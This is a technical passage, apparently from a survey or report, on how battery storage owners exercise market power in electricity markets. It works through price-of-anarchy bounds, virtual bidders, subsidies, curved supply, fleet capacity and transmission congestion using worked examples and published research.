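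Selling in advance can weaken market power. In *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993), two producers can sell output under forward contracts before they produce it. Each does so, even though this leaves both worse off and benefits consumers. As the number of forward trading rounds grows, the outcome approaches perfect competition.

Selling forward commits a producer to higher output. Once it has sold part of its output, it has less to lose from a low spot price, so it will produce more. Its rival expects this and produces less. Each producer wants that advantage, so both sell forward and total output rises. With constant unit costs and linear demand, one round of forward trading has the same effect as squaring the number of firms, so two producers behave like four. Forward trading doesn't change a monopolist's output because it has no rival to influence.

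The battery owner gains from a second market even without a rival, because it can sell at two different prices. In Allaz and Vila's setting, forward buyers foresee the spot price and will not pay more than that. In the battery model, however, the day-ahead market buys all the forecast demand regardless of the expected real-time price, and nobody else trades on the price difference. Ito and Reguant, in *Sequential markets, market power, and arbitrage*, similarly describe large producers in the electricity market of Spain and Portugal as monopolists over their residual demand who charge different prices in successive markets.

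The battery model has no commitment effect, because each firm's real-time plan depends on demand and not on its rivals' day-ahead positions. Adding one would change little. In the two-hour example, two battery firms facing fast generators would move 87% of the planner's quantity instead of 86% if they could see each other's day-ahead trades before trading again.

In later work, *Flexibility and risk transfer in electricity markets* also finds that successive markets reduce market power and raise welfare when two electricity producers compete. But *Allaz-Vila competition with non-linear costs or demands* shows that, for a broad family of curved demand and cost functions, even infinitely many rounds of forward trading do not produce perfect competition.

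### Forbidding predictable real-time sales

Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that requiring each battery's expected real-time discharge to be zero in every hour, while leaving it free to respond to surprises, increases withholding, lowers battery profits and raises generation cost. A regulator might impose this rule to stop batteries from delaying their sales, because delay is easier to see than withholding. California's bid data show a pattern consistent with delay.

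The rule removes the second market for predictable trades, so the firms return to the one-market outcome and together withhold 1/(n + 1) of the planner's quantity. In the example, the single owner sells 5 GWh day-ahead and nothing later. It moves 1.67 GWh less than without the rule, and generation cost rises by $27,800.

Anunrojwong and colleagues judge the rule by generation cost, and it fails on that measure. Their formulas also imply that the rule lowers consumers' bills for any number of firms, because it brings more storage into the market where consumers buy. In the example, bills fall by a further $66,700, while storage operators lose $33,300 and generators lose $61,100. A planner would reject the rule, but a regulator that cares mainly about consumers could reasonably prefer it.

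### Paying batteries to discharge

A regulator could instead subsidize each unit of expected battery discharge, at rates that vary by hour. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that, at any equilibrium, the subsidy reduces generation cost by no more than the regulator pays out.

The one-market example shows why. A subsidy of $8 per MWh leads the monopolist to move 6 GWh instead of 5. The monopolist collects the subsidy on all 6 GWh, including the 5 it would have moved anyway, so the subsidy costs $48,000, while generation cost falls by $18,000.

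The subsidy still increases total welfare by that $18,000 if the government can raise the money without other costs, because the payment is only a transfer. The theorem shows that a subsidy cannot pay for itself through cheaper generation, but one might still be worthwhile for another reason, such as lower emissions.

### Adding virtual bidders

Virtual bidders are traders who own no power stations or batteries. They sell electricity day-ahead and buy the same amount back in real time, or the reverse, and profit from the difference between the two prices. Market operators often welcome them because their trades bring the two prices closer together. In the battery example, a virtual bidder would sell at the day-ahead peak price of $83.33 and buy back in real time at $76.67.

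Their trades make the battery owner's problem worse. As they close the gap, the owner can no longer sell its first units at a better price than its later ones. It moves more of its trading to real time but trades less overall. The table shows the example with one storage owner and nearly all generators fast.

| Arrangement | Storage sold day-ahead and in real time (GWh) | Peak price day-ahead and in real time ($/MWh) | Storage profit | Generation cost saved | Cut in consumers' bills |
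|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade in both markets | 3.33 and 3.33 | 83.33 and 76.67 | $133,300 | $177,800 | $133,300 |
| No predictable real-time sales | 5 and 0 | 80 and 80 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| One virtual bidder | 2 and 4 | 82 and 78 | $112,000 | $168,000 | $160,000 |
| Very many virtual bidders | 0 and 5 | 80 and 80 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |

Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that, for any number of storage firms, when there are very many virtual bidders the two prices are equal and the loss is as large as if the second market did not exist. The upper limit on the price of anarchy stays at 1 + 1/[n(n + 2)], and the lower limit rises towards it as virtual bidders enter. Equal prices are therefore weak evidence that storage is working well.

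The simulations in Ito and Reguant's *Does arbitrage always improve market efficiency?* show the same pattern for large power producers in Spain and Portugal. With only a spot market, the dominant firms produced 12.8 GWh an hour, against 15.3 GWh under perfect competition. Adding a forward market raised their output to 14.9 GWh. Allowing traders to close the price gap between the two markets reduced output to 14.0 GWh, although the forward price fell from €45.1 to €42.5 per MWh and consumers paid less.

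You et al. reach the opposite conclusion about virtual bidders. In their model, the strategic firms are large buyers whose customers need a fixed amount of electricity. A single buyer leaves a fraction k_f/2 of its demand until real time, the same fraction that a single battery owner delays. Virtual bidders then buy day-ahead and sell in real time, and enough of them restore the efficient outcome.

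The results differ because the large buyer must buy all of its electricity in one market or the other, so the only waste comes from bad timing, which virtual bidders correct. A battery owner can also choose to trade less.

Of the remedies in the model, only more competition reduces withholding, delay and the weak response to surprises together. Columbia Business School, where two of the four researchers work, concludes that regulators should first encourage more batteries to enter, and turn to rules against market power once the industry is more established. However, profits fall as firms enter, which weakens the incentive for others to follow.

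### What the model leaves out

The 4/3 limit and its n-firm version still hold if the model includes battery energy losses, provided that the hours for charging and discharging are fixed in advance. They also hold if it includes the extra costs that power stations incur for changing output quickly. Adding limits on energy capacity gives a similar bound that depends on how evenly the firms share the capacity. The model requires each battery to end the day with the charge it started with. That is close to what happens in California, where the fleet's average net output over a day, in either direction, was between 1% and 3% of its power capacity in 2022–2024.

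Anunrojwong and colleagues also let power stations inflate their bids, in a simpler version with one market, one battery and known demand. Generation became more expensive, but the battery still moved half the planner's quantity.

Omitting transmission limits is more serious. The model has one price for the whole market, so every battery competes with every other. When power lines are full, a battery may compete only with the few rivals on its side of the bottleneck, and the number of firms in the wider market then overstates its competition.

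The model also assumes that everyone has the same forecast and that its probabilities are correct. Real operators disagree about evening conditions, and a careful one may hold back charge in case a power station fails or prices jump. A regulator could not distinguish this caution from withholding to raise prices without knowing what the operator expected when it decided not to sell.

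## How the shape of the supply curve changes the loss

The 4/3 limit on the price of anarchy depends on a linear supply curve. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that with linear supply, a single battery owner never wastes more than a quarter of the value of storage, regardless of how demand behaves or what ordinary limits the equipment has. If the supply curve isn't linear, the owner can waste almost all of that value.

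### Why a straight line limits the loss to a quarter

Write D for demand over the day and B for a battery schedule, which is positive when the battery discharges and negative when it charges. Let ⟨D, B⟩ be demand multiplied by discharge, added up over the day and averaged over everything that might happen. Let |B|² be the same sum for discharge squared. If the price is α + βq and the battery ends the day with the charge it started with, then

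storage value = β(⟨D, B⟩ − ½|B|²),

profit = β(⟨D, B⟩ − |B|²).

The constant α drops out because the battery buys as much as it sells. The two expressions differ only in the factor of one-half, because the owner earns the final, narrowed spread on every unit.

Let M be the schedule that maximises profit and W the planner's schedule. The proof requires the operating limits to be convex, which means that any blend of two permitted schedules is also permitted. Limits on power, on energy capacity and on how fast output can change all have this property. The owner could therefore shift M slightly towards doing nothing, or slightly towards W. Neither shift can raise profit, since M is already the best schedule, and this gives two conditions:

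⟨D, M⟩ ≥ 2|M|²,

⟨D, M⟩ − ⟨D, W⟩ ≥ 2|M|² − 2⟨M, W⟩.

To show that M delivers at least three-quarters of the planner's storage value, take four times the value of M minus three times the value of W. Divided by β/2, this is

[2⟨D, M⟩ − 4|M|²] + 6[⟨D, M⟩ − ⟨D, W⟩] + 3|W|².

The condition for doing nothing makes the first bracket at least zero. The condition for moving towards W makes the middle term at least 12|M|² − 12⟨M, W⟩. The whole expression is therefore at least

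12|M|² − 12⟨M, W⟩ + 3|W|² = 3|2M − W|²,

which is a square and cannot be negative.

The proof does not depend on the pattern of demand, so the result holds for any mix of forecast and unexpected demand. The loss is a full quarter only if the planner would trade exactly twice as much as the owner at every moment, and the squared term shows that it is otherwise smaller. If the battery is so small that the owner and the planner would both use it fully, W equals M and there is no loss. For n equal firms, the same steps give the formula from the linear model.

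A straight supply curve limits the loss only if the storage plant's operating limits are convex, meaning that the plant can also run at any level between two feasible ones. In the two-hour example, with prices of 10 + 2q and demand of 20 and 40 GW, a plant might have to move either 11 GWh or nothing. Moving 11 GWh would save $198,000 in generation cost, almost as much as the planner's ideal of 10 GWh. But it would raise the off-peak price to $72 and lower the peak price to $68, so a private owner would lose money by running the plant and would leave it idle, losing all the value of storage.

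### A curve that breaks the limit

Real supply curves tend to bend upwards, because the last power stations to start cost far more than the rest. Jiang and colleagues show how much damage a bend can do with an example in which demand is 1 for half the day and 0 for the other half. The price at output z depends on a small number δ:

- up to z = 1/2, the price is 2;
- from 1/2 to 1 − δ, it is 1/(1 − z);
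- above 1 − δ, it climbs in a straight line from 1/δ to 2/δ.

The planner moves 1/2, which levels output and brings the price down to 2 all day. If an owner moves x, where x is between δ and 1/2, the peak price falls to 1/x, so sales revenue is x × 1/x = 1 for any x in that range. Buying the energy costs 2x, so moving more only lowers profit. The owner therefore moves only δ − δ², which keeps the peak price on the steep top of the curve.

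If δ is 0.01 and the off-peak price is $50 per MWh, the peak price without storage is $5,000. The owner moves about 2% of the planner's quantity, and the peak price falls only to $2,525. Adding up the areas under the curve gives an exact price of anarchy of

(½ − ln 2δ) / [1.5(1 − δ)²].

| δ | Peak price without storage, as a multiple of off-peak price | Share of planner's quantity moved | Price of anarchy | Share of storage value lost |
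|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 18% | 1.74 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2% | 3.00 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 4.49 | 78% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 9.08 | 89% |

The price of anarchy has no upper limit, but each tenfold cut in δ adds only about 1.5 to it. A value of 9 therefore requires a peak price a million times the off-peak price.

The loss can't grow faster than a logarithm for any supply curve with two demand levels and no equipment limits. If the owner's best possible profit is π, moving x units cannot earn more than π, so the spread at x is at most π/x. Adding up π/x from the owner's quantity to the planner's shows that the lost value is at most π multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities. The units that the owner does move are worth at least π to society. The price of anarchy is therefore at most

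1 + ln(planner's quantity / owner's quantity).

An owner who moves a fiftieth of what the planner would has a price of anarchy of at most 4.9.

A steep supply curve doesn't by itself increase the loss. If the price is flat until the last 1% of peak demand and then climbs in a straight line, however sharply, the planner moves that 1%, the owner moves half of it, and the price of anarchy is again 4/3. The unlimited loss in the example comes from the long shoulder below the steep top, where the price is much lower but energy is still worth moving. Smoothing the corners doesn't remove this loss, since Jiang and colleagues get the same result from convex polynomials that closely follow the curve.

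### Power-law prices

Power laws, in which the price is proportional to output raised to a power d, lie between the straight line and this extreme. The supply curve bends more sharply as d increases. Jiang and colleagues study power laws with two known levels of demand and no equipment limits, a much narrower setting than the 4/3 theorem's.

The worst example has a very short peak and no demand for the rest of the day. The owner can buy over so many hours that the off-peak price stays close to zero. If peak demand is 1 and the owner sells x, the peak price is proportional to (1 − x)^d. The owner's revenue is highest at x = 1/(d + 1), while the planner would serve almost the whole peak from storage. The share of storage value lost approaches (d/(d + 1))^(d+1).

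| Power d | Share of planner's quantity moved | Price of anarchy | Share of storage value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 50% | 1.333 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 1.421 | 29.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.463 | 31.6% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.540 | 35.0% |
| No limit | Approaches 0% | 1.582 | 36.8% |

For d = 2, the price of anarchy in this example is 27/19, and Jiang and colleagues prove that no other pattern of two demand levels is worse. For higher powers, the example gives only a lower bound on the worst case. This bound rises towards e/(e − 1), about 1.58, as the power increases. They also prove an upper bound of 2 for every power, by showing that the owner must trade at least a certain quantity and that this quantity captures at least half of storage value. They conjecture that the short peak is the worst case for every whole-number power, and their numerical tests support this. If they are right,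 the loss for these powers cannot exceed 36.8% of storage value.

With a power-law supply curve, the owner may withhold nearly everything and still deliver most of the benefit. At d = 10, it moves 9% of the planner's quantity but captures 65% of storage value, because the price falls so quickly that the trades it withholds are worth little. The withheld trades are worth far more with the δ curve, which has a much longer shoulder.

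The loss depends on the length of the peak as well as the supply curve. With quadratic prices and peak and off-peak periods of equal length, the price of anarchy is exactly 4/3, because the gap between the two prices falls linearly as storage shifts more energy. If the peak lasts most of the day and demand briefly drops to zero, the price of anarchy can fall to about 1.30. Calculating the loss therefore requires knowing how demand varies over the day, in addition to a supply curve fitted to market data.

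### What ordinary Cournot markets add

When supply is curved and there are two periods and no equipment limits, the price spread between them still acts as the demand curve for moving energy, so older results about curved demand apply directly.

Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand*, measure the curvature of demand with c̄, the slope of the demand curve at the equilibrium divided by its average slope between the equilibrium and the social optimum. They prove that a monopolist delivers at least 3/(3 + c̄) of the greatest possible welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 1 + c̄/3. A linear demand curve has c̄ = 1, which again gives a bound of 4/3.

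In the short-peak example, c̄ equals the power d, so the bound is 1.67 for quadratic prices, where the true value is 1.42, and 4.33 for tenth-power prices, where the true value is 1.54. For the δ curve with δ = 0.01, c̄ is about 50 and the bound is 17.5, while the true value is 3. The bound is valid but very loose for sharp bends, because it depends on the slope where the owner stops and not on how much value lies beyond that point.

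For several suppliers with a straight demand line, the guarantee is two-thirds of the maximum welfare instead of three-quarters, because Tsitsiklis and Xu allow suppliers to have different costs. In their example with ten suppliers, higher-cost producers take business from a lower-cost one, and the market achieves 69% of the maximum welfare, less than the 75% it would achieve if all ten colluded. This loss does not arise among storage firms with equally efficient batteries.

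*Efficiency and surplus bounds in Cournot competition* (Anderson and Renault, 2002) gives an exact formula for the welfare loss with equal firms and a family of demand curves that includes straight lines and exponentials. Curvature hardly matters within this family. A monopoly loses at most about 26% of the possible welfare and a duopoly at most about 12%, compared with 25% and 11% for a straight line. A severe loss therefore requires a demand curve outside this family.

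### Several firms and a curved supply line

Nobody has proved how large the loss can be when several storage firms face a nonlinear supply curve over a full day, with uncertain demand and equipment limits. Jiang and colleagues list this case as an open problem. Their proof for n firms uses a potential function that works only when prices are linear.

Simple cases suggest that competition still works well. In the short-peak example with n equal firms, the loss when each firm makes its best choice is (d/(n + d))^(d+1), where d is the power in the price curve. With two firms, the loss is 11.1% for linear prices, 12.5% for quadratic prices and 13.5% for the tenth power. With three firms, the corresponding losses are 6.3%, 6.4% and 5.6%.

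A second firm has an even larger effect on the δ curve. With δ = 0.01, two firms together move half of the planner's quantity instead of 2%, and the loss falls from 67% to 4.4%. In the dollar version, the peak price falls to $100 instead of $2,525. A monopolist can keep the price near the top of the curve by selling almost nothing, but a firm whose rival is already selling an eighth of peak demand can't bring the price back there even by selling nothing.

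A different curve could still cause a large loss with two firms, or with any fixed number. Condorelli and Szentes (2021), in *Surplus Sharing in Cournot Oligopoly*, find the worst demand curve for each number of identical firms. As in the δ example, each firm earns the same revenue over a wide range of quantities, but here that revenue also depends on what its rivals sell. Their formulas imply that, if the highest spread on such a curve is 100 times the lowest, the price of anarchy can reach 5.6 with one firm, 3.3 with two and 1.9 with five. Adding firms always reduces the worst case, but much more slowly than in the linear model.

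These curves are tailored to a particular number of firms, so a real supply curve is unlikely to match one closely. They also begin with a flat stretch at the maximum price, so the matching supply curve is not convex.

*On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games* (Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros, 2018) studies a related game in which electric vehicles buy electricity but do not sell it. When the price is proportional to a power of demand, the loss shrinks to zero as the fleet grows. For more general curves, the paper proves only that the loss stays bounded.

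### When real markets resemble the bad case

The danger is greatest when demand comes close to available supply and one storage owner could relieve the shortage alone. Texas deliberately makes the top of its supply curve steep by adding a scarcity price of up to $5,000 per MWh as spare generating capacity shrinks. *Impact of Wind-Solar-Battery Growth on Electricity Prices* (2026) models this curve with scarcity prices that start when reserves fall to about a tenth of peak demand. The price therefore climbs over a wide range of output, more like the δ curve's long shoulder than a sudden jump.

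A price cap limits how extreme the curve can become. With a $50 off-peak price, the Texas cap of $5,000 corresponds to δ = 0.01 and a price of anarchy of 3 for a monopolist. With an off-peak price of A$50, Australia's 2025–26 cap of A$20,300 corresponds to a price of anarchy of about 3.9, so a cap four times as high relative to the off-peak price adds less than one to the ratio.

A price cap also flattens the top of the curve. While the price is at the cap, selling another MWh does not lower it, so even a monopolist keeps selling and starts withholding only when the next MWh would end the shortage. Suppose the first 1 GWh earns a spread of $5,000 per MWh and the next 10 GWh would earn $300. An owner who stops at 1 GWh earns $5 million, while selling all 11 GWh would reduce the spread on all of it to $300 per MWh and earn $3.3 million. The owner therefore stops at 1 GWh, and society loses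 $3 million of a possible $8 million, or 37.5%. With two price levels, the loss is always less than half.

Electricity can become scarce even when demand is moderate, as it did in New South Wales on 10 October 2025, when prices reached the Australian cap, according to Energy-Storage.news' *New South Wales electricity prices hit AU$20,300/MWh cap*. The Australian Energy Regulator examined 14 days with significant prices in April–June 2026, when half-hourly energy prices peaked at between A$251 and A$20,300. It attributed them to local conditions, such as which generators were available, rather than to high prices across the whole quarter. A region can therefore reach the steep part of its own supply curve while the wider market has plenty of capacity.

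Periods of scarcity are rare, but they can supply much of storage's value. If scarcity days provided 30% of that value and a monopolist wasted two-thirds of it, while wasting a quarter of the value on ordinary days, the overall loss would be 37.5%. The importance of scarcity also varies greatly from year to year. *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* (2026) reports a standard deviation of day-ahead prices in Houston of more than $850 per MWh in 2021, a year of extreme weather, and about $200 in 2023. In simulations calibrated to California and Texas, Anunrojwong and colleagues find that a single strategic battery causes only moderate losses overall, though losses can be much larger in the few hours when supply nearly runs out.

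Reserve markets make withholding harder. In the Texas model, a battery whose owner holds back energy can still count as reserve if it has spare power and enough charge, and more reserve lowers the scarcity price. An owner who wants to keep the price high must therefore withhold the battery from both the energy and reserve markets.

Who owns the batteries also matters. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) finds that Australian batteries affect prices most when their capacity is close to the margin between supply and demand, mainly at the evening peak. But in Britain's balancing market, the price-setting role is spread across so many batteries that none could influence the price alone, according to *Decarbonising price formation* (2026). That finding is about individual batteries, and one company may control several.

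Caution can look like withholding here too. Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026), in *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, model a battery that cannot affect prices and find that, when its charge is low, greater uncertainty about later prices raises the price it asks. The steep top of the supply curve makes price spikes larger, which strengthens both the case for caution and the incentive to withhold.

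## Limited capacity, unequal ownership and transmission limits

The losses described so far arise because a large owner leaves some of its storage idle. An owner does this only if it has more storage than it wants to use, so the losses depend on the size of the fleet as well as the number of owners.

### When capacity is scarce

In the earlier two-hour market, the price is 10 + 2q and demand is 20 GW in one hour and 40 GW in the other. Without capacity limits, the planner moves 10 GWh and a monopolist moves 5. Now suppose the batteries together can deliver only K GWh.

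If the fleet's capacity K is 5 GWh or less, the monopolist and the planner both use all of it, so the price of anarchy is 1. With a 4 GWh fleet, for example, the last MWh earns the monopolist a spread of $24 and lowers its earnings on its other trades by $16, so using the full capacity is still profitable. The planner would leave the same $24 spread, so a wide spread is not in itself a sign of withholding.

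With a 6 GWh fleet, ownership starts to matter:

- A monopolist stops at 5 GWh and saves $150,000 in generation cost. The planner moves all 6 and saves $168,000, so the price of anarchy is 1.12.
- Two firms with 3 GWh each use all of it, because each would want to move 3.33 GWh if it could. There is no loss.
- If one firm owns 5 GWh and the other owns 1, the small firm uses its whole battery. The large firm then faces a market that needs 9 more GWh and moves half of that, 4.5 GWh. Together they move 5.5 GWh and save $159,500, so the price of anarchy is about 1.05.

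With n equal firms, each firm wants to move X*/(n + 1), where X* is the amount that a planner with unlimited capacity would move, and each owns capacity K/n. Firms therefore withhold only when the fleet's total capacity, K, exceeds n/(n + 1) of X*. A larger fleet needs more firms to prevent withholding. One firm is enough if the fleet can move half of X*, four if it can move 80%, nine for 90% and 19 for 95%. If the fleet could level prices completely, some withholding would remain however many firms there were.

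Keeping the welfare loss small is much easier than eliminating it. With four equal firms, the loss is at most 4% of storage value at any fleet size, because the trades they forgo are worth little. Withholding can still become a problem without a merger if every owner adds capacity. With two equal firms, the loss is zero when the fleet is 6 GWh but 11% of storage value when it reaches 10 GWh.

With more than two hours, an operator can fill its battery and still sell the energy in the wrong hours. Suppose the off-peak hour comes before two peak hours, with demand of 40 and 36 GW, and a monopolist has 4 GWh of storage. The planner sells all of it in the first peak hour, which brings demand on generators down to 36 GW in both peak hours. The monopolist sells 3 GWh in the first and 1 GWh in the second, to limit how far its sales push down the price it receives. Both fill the battery, but the planner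 saves $128,000 and the monopolist $126,000. A 2 GW limit on discharging, with no limit on charging, would remove this difference, since both would have to sell 2 GWh in each peak hour.

Jiang and colleagues model limited energy capacity as a cap on the net energy that the battery can absorb or release between any two moments. This is equivalent to requiring that some starting charge exists from which the battery never runs empty or exceeds its capacity. Their worst-case limits on the loss still hold under this cap, so scarce capacity can bring the price of anarchy below the value given by the formula for equal firms but never above it.

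### Unequal owners

The example with 5 and 1 GWh follows a rule that holds for any set of owners in the two-hour market. Let s be the shortfall, which is X* minus the total the firms move. Every firm would like to move s, so each moves s or its whole capacity, whichever is smaller.

No owner therefore withholds capacity if the largest owner's capacity is at most X* − K, the shortfall that would remain with the whole fleet in use. In the example, X* − K is 4 GWh, so two owners with 4 and 2 GWh would use all their capacity, while two with 5 and 1 GWh would leave some unused. The number of firms that own the rest of the fleet doesn't affect this test.

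Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index H, the sum of the squared capacity shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n equal firms. With linear prices,

price of anarchy ≤ 1 + ½[H − 1/(n + 2)].

This limit also applies to longer days, uncertain demand and convex equipment constraints. It assumes that all batteries have the same ratio of energy to power, so an owner with a third of the fleet could carry out a third of any schedule the whole fleet could follow.

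The proof extends the one for a single owner. Let bᵢ be the schedule of owner i, wᵢ its share of capacity, B the total schedule and W the planner's. No owner can gain by shifting its schedule slightly towards doing nothing, or slightly towards its share of the planner's schedule, wᵢW. Adding up these conditions shows that, for any number ρ of at least 1, ρ times the equilibrium storage value minus the planner's storage value is at least β times

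ρΣ|bᵢ|² + (ρ/2)|B|² − Σ(1 + wᵢ)⟨bᵢ, W⟩ + ½|W|².

The minimum of this expression over the bᵢ is never negative if ρ is at least 1 + ½[H − 1/(n + 2)], so the price of anarchy cannot exceed that number.

For n equal firms, H = 1/n and the limit becomes 1 + 1/[n(n + 2)], which matches the earlier formula. For two firms that own 5 and 1 GWh, H is about 0.72 and the limit is 1.24, well above the true value of 1.05. The limit therefore allows a loss of 19% of storage value, while the actual loss is 5%.

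Most of the difference comes from fleet size, which the index does not measure. The table shows the share of storage value lost in the two-hour market for fleets of different sizes with the 5-to-1 split.

| Fleet size | One owner | Two owners, split 5 to 1 | Two equal owners | Four equal owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GWh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 GWh | 10.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 GWh | 21.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
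| 10 GWh | 25.0% | 17.4% | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| 20 GWh | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| Limit from the Herfindahl index | 25.0% | 19.1% | 11.1% | 4.0% |

The limit is approximately correct for unequal owners when the storage fleet is about as large as the planner needs. When the fleet is much larger, even the smaller owner has all the storage it wants, so the two owners behave as equals regardless of their capacity shares.

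Two fleets can also have the same index and different losses. Four equal owners have an index of 0.25, and so does a fleet in which one firm owns half and many tiny firms own the rest. If each fleet has 10 GWh, the four equal owners move 8 GWh and lose 4% of storage value. In the other fleet, the tiny firms move 5 GWh and the large firm moves 2.5 GWh, so the market loses 6.3%, the same as with three equal firms. A regulator who knows the size of the fleet can therefore learn more from comparing the largest owner's capacity with X* − K than from the index.

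### Energy lost in storage

One might expect energy losses to change the welfare comparison, but the planner has the same equipment and bears the same losses.

Suppose storage in the two-hour market returns 80% of the energy it buys. To sell x GWh at the peak, an operator buys 1.25x GWh off-peak. The first MWh sold now saves $90 − 1.25 × $50 = $27.50 instead of $40, and the saving per MWh falls by $5.125 with each further GWh sold. The planner stops when the saving per MWh reaches zero, at 5.37 GWh. A monopolist stops at half that amount, 2.68 GWh, and again achieves three-quarters of the planner's total saving. The losses reduce the planner's total saving from $200,000 to about $73,800, but the price of anarchy is still 4/3. With n equal firms, the total quantity sold is again n/(n + 1) of the planner's.

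When batteries lose energy, the planner wants to move less of it, so a monopolist starts withholding at a smaller fleet size. A monopolist whose batteries can deliver 5 GWh uses them fully if they lose no energy. If they return only 80% of what they store, it delivers 2.68 GWh while the planner would deliver all 5, so nearly a quarter of the storage value is lost.

Over a longer day, the proofs of the limits on the price of anarchy require the hours for charging and discharging to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, energy losses can make a weighted average of two feasible schedules infeasible. Suppose one schedule buys 1.25 MWh in the morning and sells 1 MWh at noon, while another buys 1.25 MWh at noon and sells 1 MWh in the evening. Their simple average buys 0.625 MWh in the morning, buys a net 0.125 MWh at noon and sells 0.5 MWh in the evening. Because buying and selling at noon partly cancel,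 less energy passes through the battery and less is lost. The battery therefore ends the day with 0.1 MWh too much, which violates the requirement that it return to its starting charge.

Fixing the charging and discharging hours rules out such pairs, because noon is then one or the other in every schedule. This restriction is mild where solar power makes electricity cheap at midday and expensive in the evening almost every day, but stronger in a windy system where the cheap hours change from day to day. If the operator could discard unwanted energy, the blended schedule would be feasible again, and the limits would hold whichever hours it chose.

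### How a full line creates a local monopoly

These results all assume one price for the whole market. Many markets, including those in the United States, calculate a separate price at each location. Ignoring line losses, these prices are equal when power lines have spare capacity, because cheap generation anywhere can serve demand anywhere. Once a line is full, local generators have to meet any extra demand on the importing side, and the prices separate. *Storage-Based Strategic Manipulation of Constraint-Binding Patterns in Power Networks* (Davoudi, Mou and Qin, 2026) puts the cost of such congestion in the United States at more than $11.5 billion in 2023.

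Consider a city that imports electricity over a transmission line from a large market with many storage owners. The market price is $50 per MWh in the off-peak hour and $90 in the peak hour, regardless of what the city does. Off-peak, the line has spare capacity, so the city also pays $50. At the peak, the line is full and expensive local generators push the city's price to $170. Each GWh that a battery in the city sells at the peak lowers the city's price by $20, until it reaches the market price of $90.

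A single firm owns the only storage in the city, a 4 GWh battery. If it sells everything, the city's price drops to $90 and the firm earns $160,000. If it sells only 3 GWh, the price stays at $110 and the firm earns $180,000, so it holds back 1 GWh. A planner would sell all 4 GWh and save $320,000 in generation cost. The firm's choice saves $270,000, which is 16% less.

When the transmission line into a storage firm's area is full during the peak, distant rivals cannot compete with the firm because their electricity cannot get through. This is true even though the firm might own only 1% of the storage in the whole market, and the market's Herfindahl index might be close to zero. Jiang and colleagues give transmission constraints as one reason for modelling a battery as a single firm with the power to move prices.

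The earlier capacity rule also applies inside the city, using local numbers. When the line is full, lowering the city's peak price to $50 would take 6 GWh of storage. Two equal firms therefore fully use any fleet up to two-thirds of that, or 4 GWh, so splitting the battery equally between two owners would end the withholding.

Another gigawatt of line capacity would also end the withholding. The city's peak price without storage would fall to $150. The owner could then earn at most $125,000 while keeping the line full, by selling 2.5 GWh at $100, but would earn $160,000 by selling all 4 GWh at the outside price. Even a modest increase in line capacity can have a large effect on a local monopolist, because it makes keeping the local price high less profitable.

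In a larger network, the boundary of the local market is harder to find because power can usually reach a place by several routes. *Equilibria in Network Constrained Energy Markets* (2022) models producers and a market maker in several markets joined by links of limited capacity. It relates price differences between the markets to saturated cuts, which are sets of lines at capacity that together separate one part of the network from the rest. Counting the storage firms on one side of such a cut gives a better idea of competition than counting all the firms in the market. This count can change within the day as lines reach capacity and free up again.

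### Several owners on a network

*Strategic Storage Operation in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Huang, Xu and Courcoubetis, 2021) gives the most general results for competing storage owners on a network. Each owner maximises its own profit, while a central operator dispatches the power stations to maximise total welfare. The game has exactly one Cournot equilibrium, which Huang and colleagues show is the solution to a convex optimisation problem. Any local optimum of a convex problem is also a global optimum, so a computer can solve for the equilibrium directly, without simulating the owners responding to each other in turn. In the linear model with one price, the equilibrium can similarly be found by optimising the potential function.

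Welfare at the equilibrium is also provably never lower than it would be without storage. The owners' trades bring prices closer together, and every unit is traded at the resulting prices, so the first units moved are worth more to society than they earn. The welfare gain is therefore at least as large as the owners' combined profit, which is never negative because any owner can stay idle and earn nothing. The argument requires that owners profit only from trading energy. It can fail if they also hold financial transmission rights, which pay out when prices differ between locations.

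As the number of symmetric owners increases without limit, welfare approaches the planner's level. This result applies to networks in which all owners have the same opportunities, and is of little use for predicting welfare where each congested area has one owner. In the city example, a hundred new owners on the far side of the full line would not make the local owner sell any more. Huang and colleagues checked their results on a standard test network with 24 locations.

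Timing affects how much an owner can exploit the network. In a conference version with the same main title, Huang, Xu and Courcoubetis (2019) have the owners and the operator move simultaneously. Each owner therefore takes the operator's dispatch and the resulting power flows as given, so it cannot plan to fill a line or keep one full. In the model of Davoudi and colleagues, a single firm with batteries at several locations commits to its schedule before the operator dispatches the power stations. The firm can therefore predict which lines will fill in response and schedule its batteries accordingly.

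That foresight makes the owner's problem harder. As long as the same lines are full and the same generators are at their limits, local prices change linearly with the owner's schedule. When a line fills or clears, prices stay continuous but become more or less sensitive to further trades. In the city battery example, an owner with 4.4 GWh earns more by selling 3 GWh and leaving the line congested ($180,000) than by selling everything ($176,000). With 4.6 GWh, it earns $184,000 by selling everything, so a small increase in capacity raises its sales from 3 to 4.6 GWh. Because profit can have several peaks, Davoudi and colleagues solve one convex problem for each combination of full lines and generators at their limits, then compare the results.

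The paper says the owner manipulates the network if its schedule produces a combination of binding transmission limits that would not occur under any optimal schedule of a planner with the same batteries. A limit counts only if relaxing it would reduce costs. The 4 GWh city battery meets this definition because the planner would sell just enough to make extra line capacity worthless, whereas extra capacity remains valuable under the owner's schedule. A full line is not enough to show manipulation, since the planner may leave some lines congested too.

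Davoudi and colleagues suggest that the system operator could either reject schedules that lead to undesirable congestion or limit how much storage one firm may control at each location. Neither remedy requires changing how the market sets prices. The capacity limit addresses local concentration directly, provided that the storage above the limit goes to a competing owner rather than going unbuilt.

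### South Australia and the choice of pricing system

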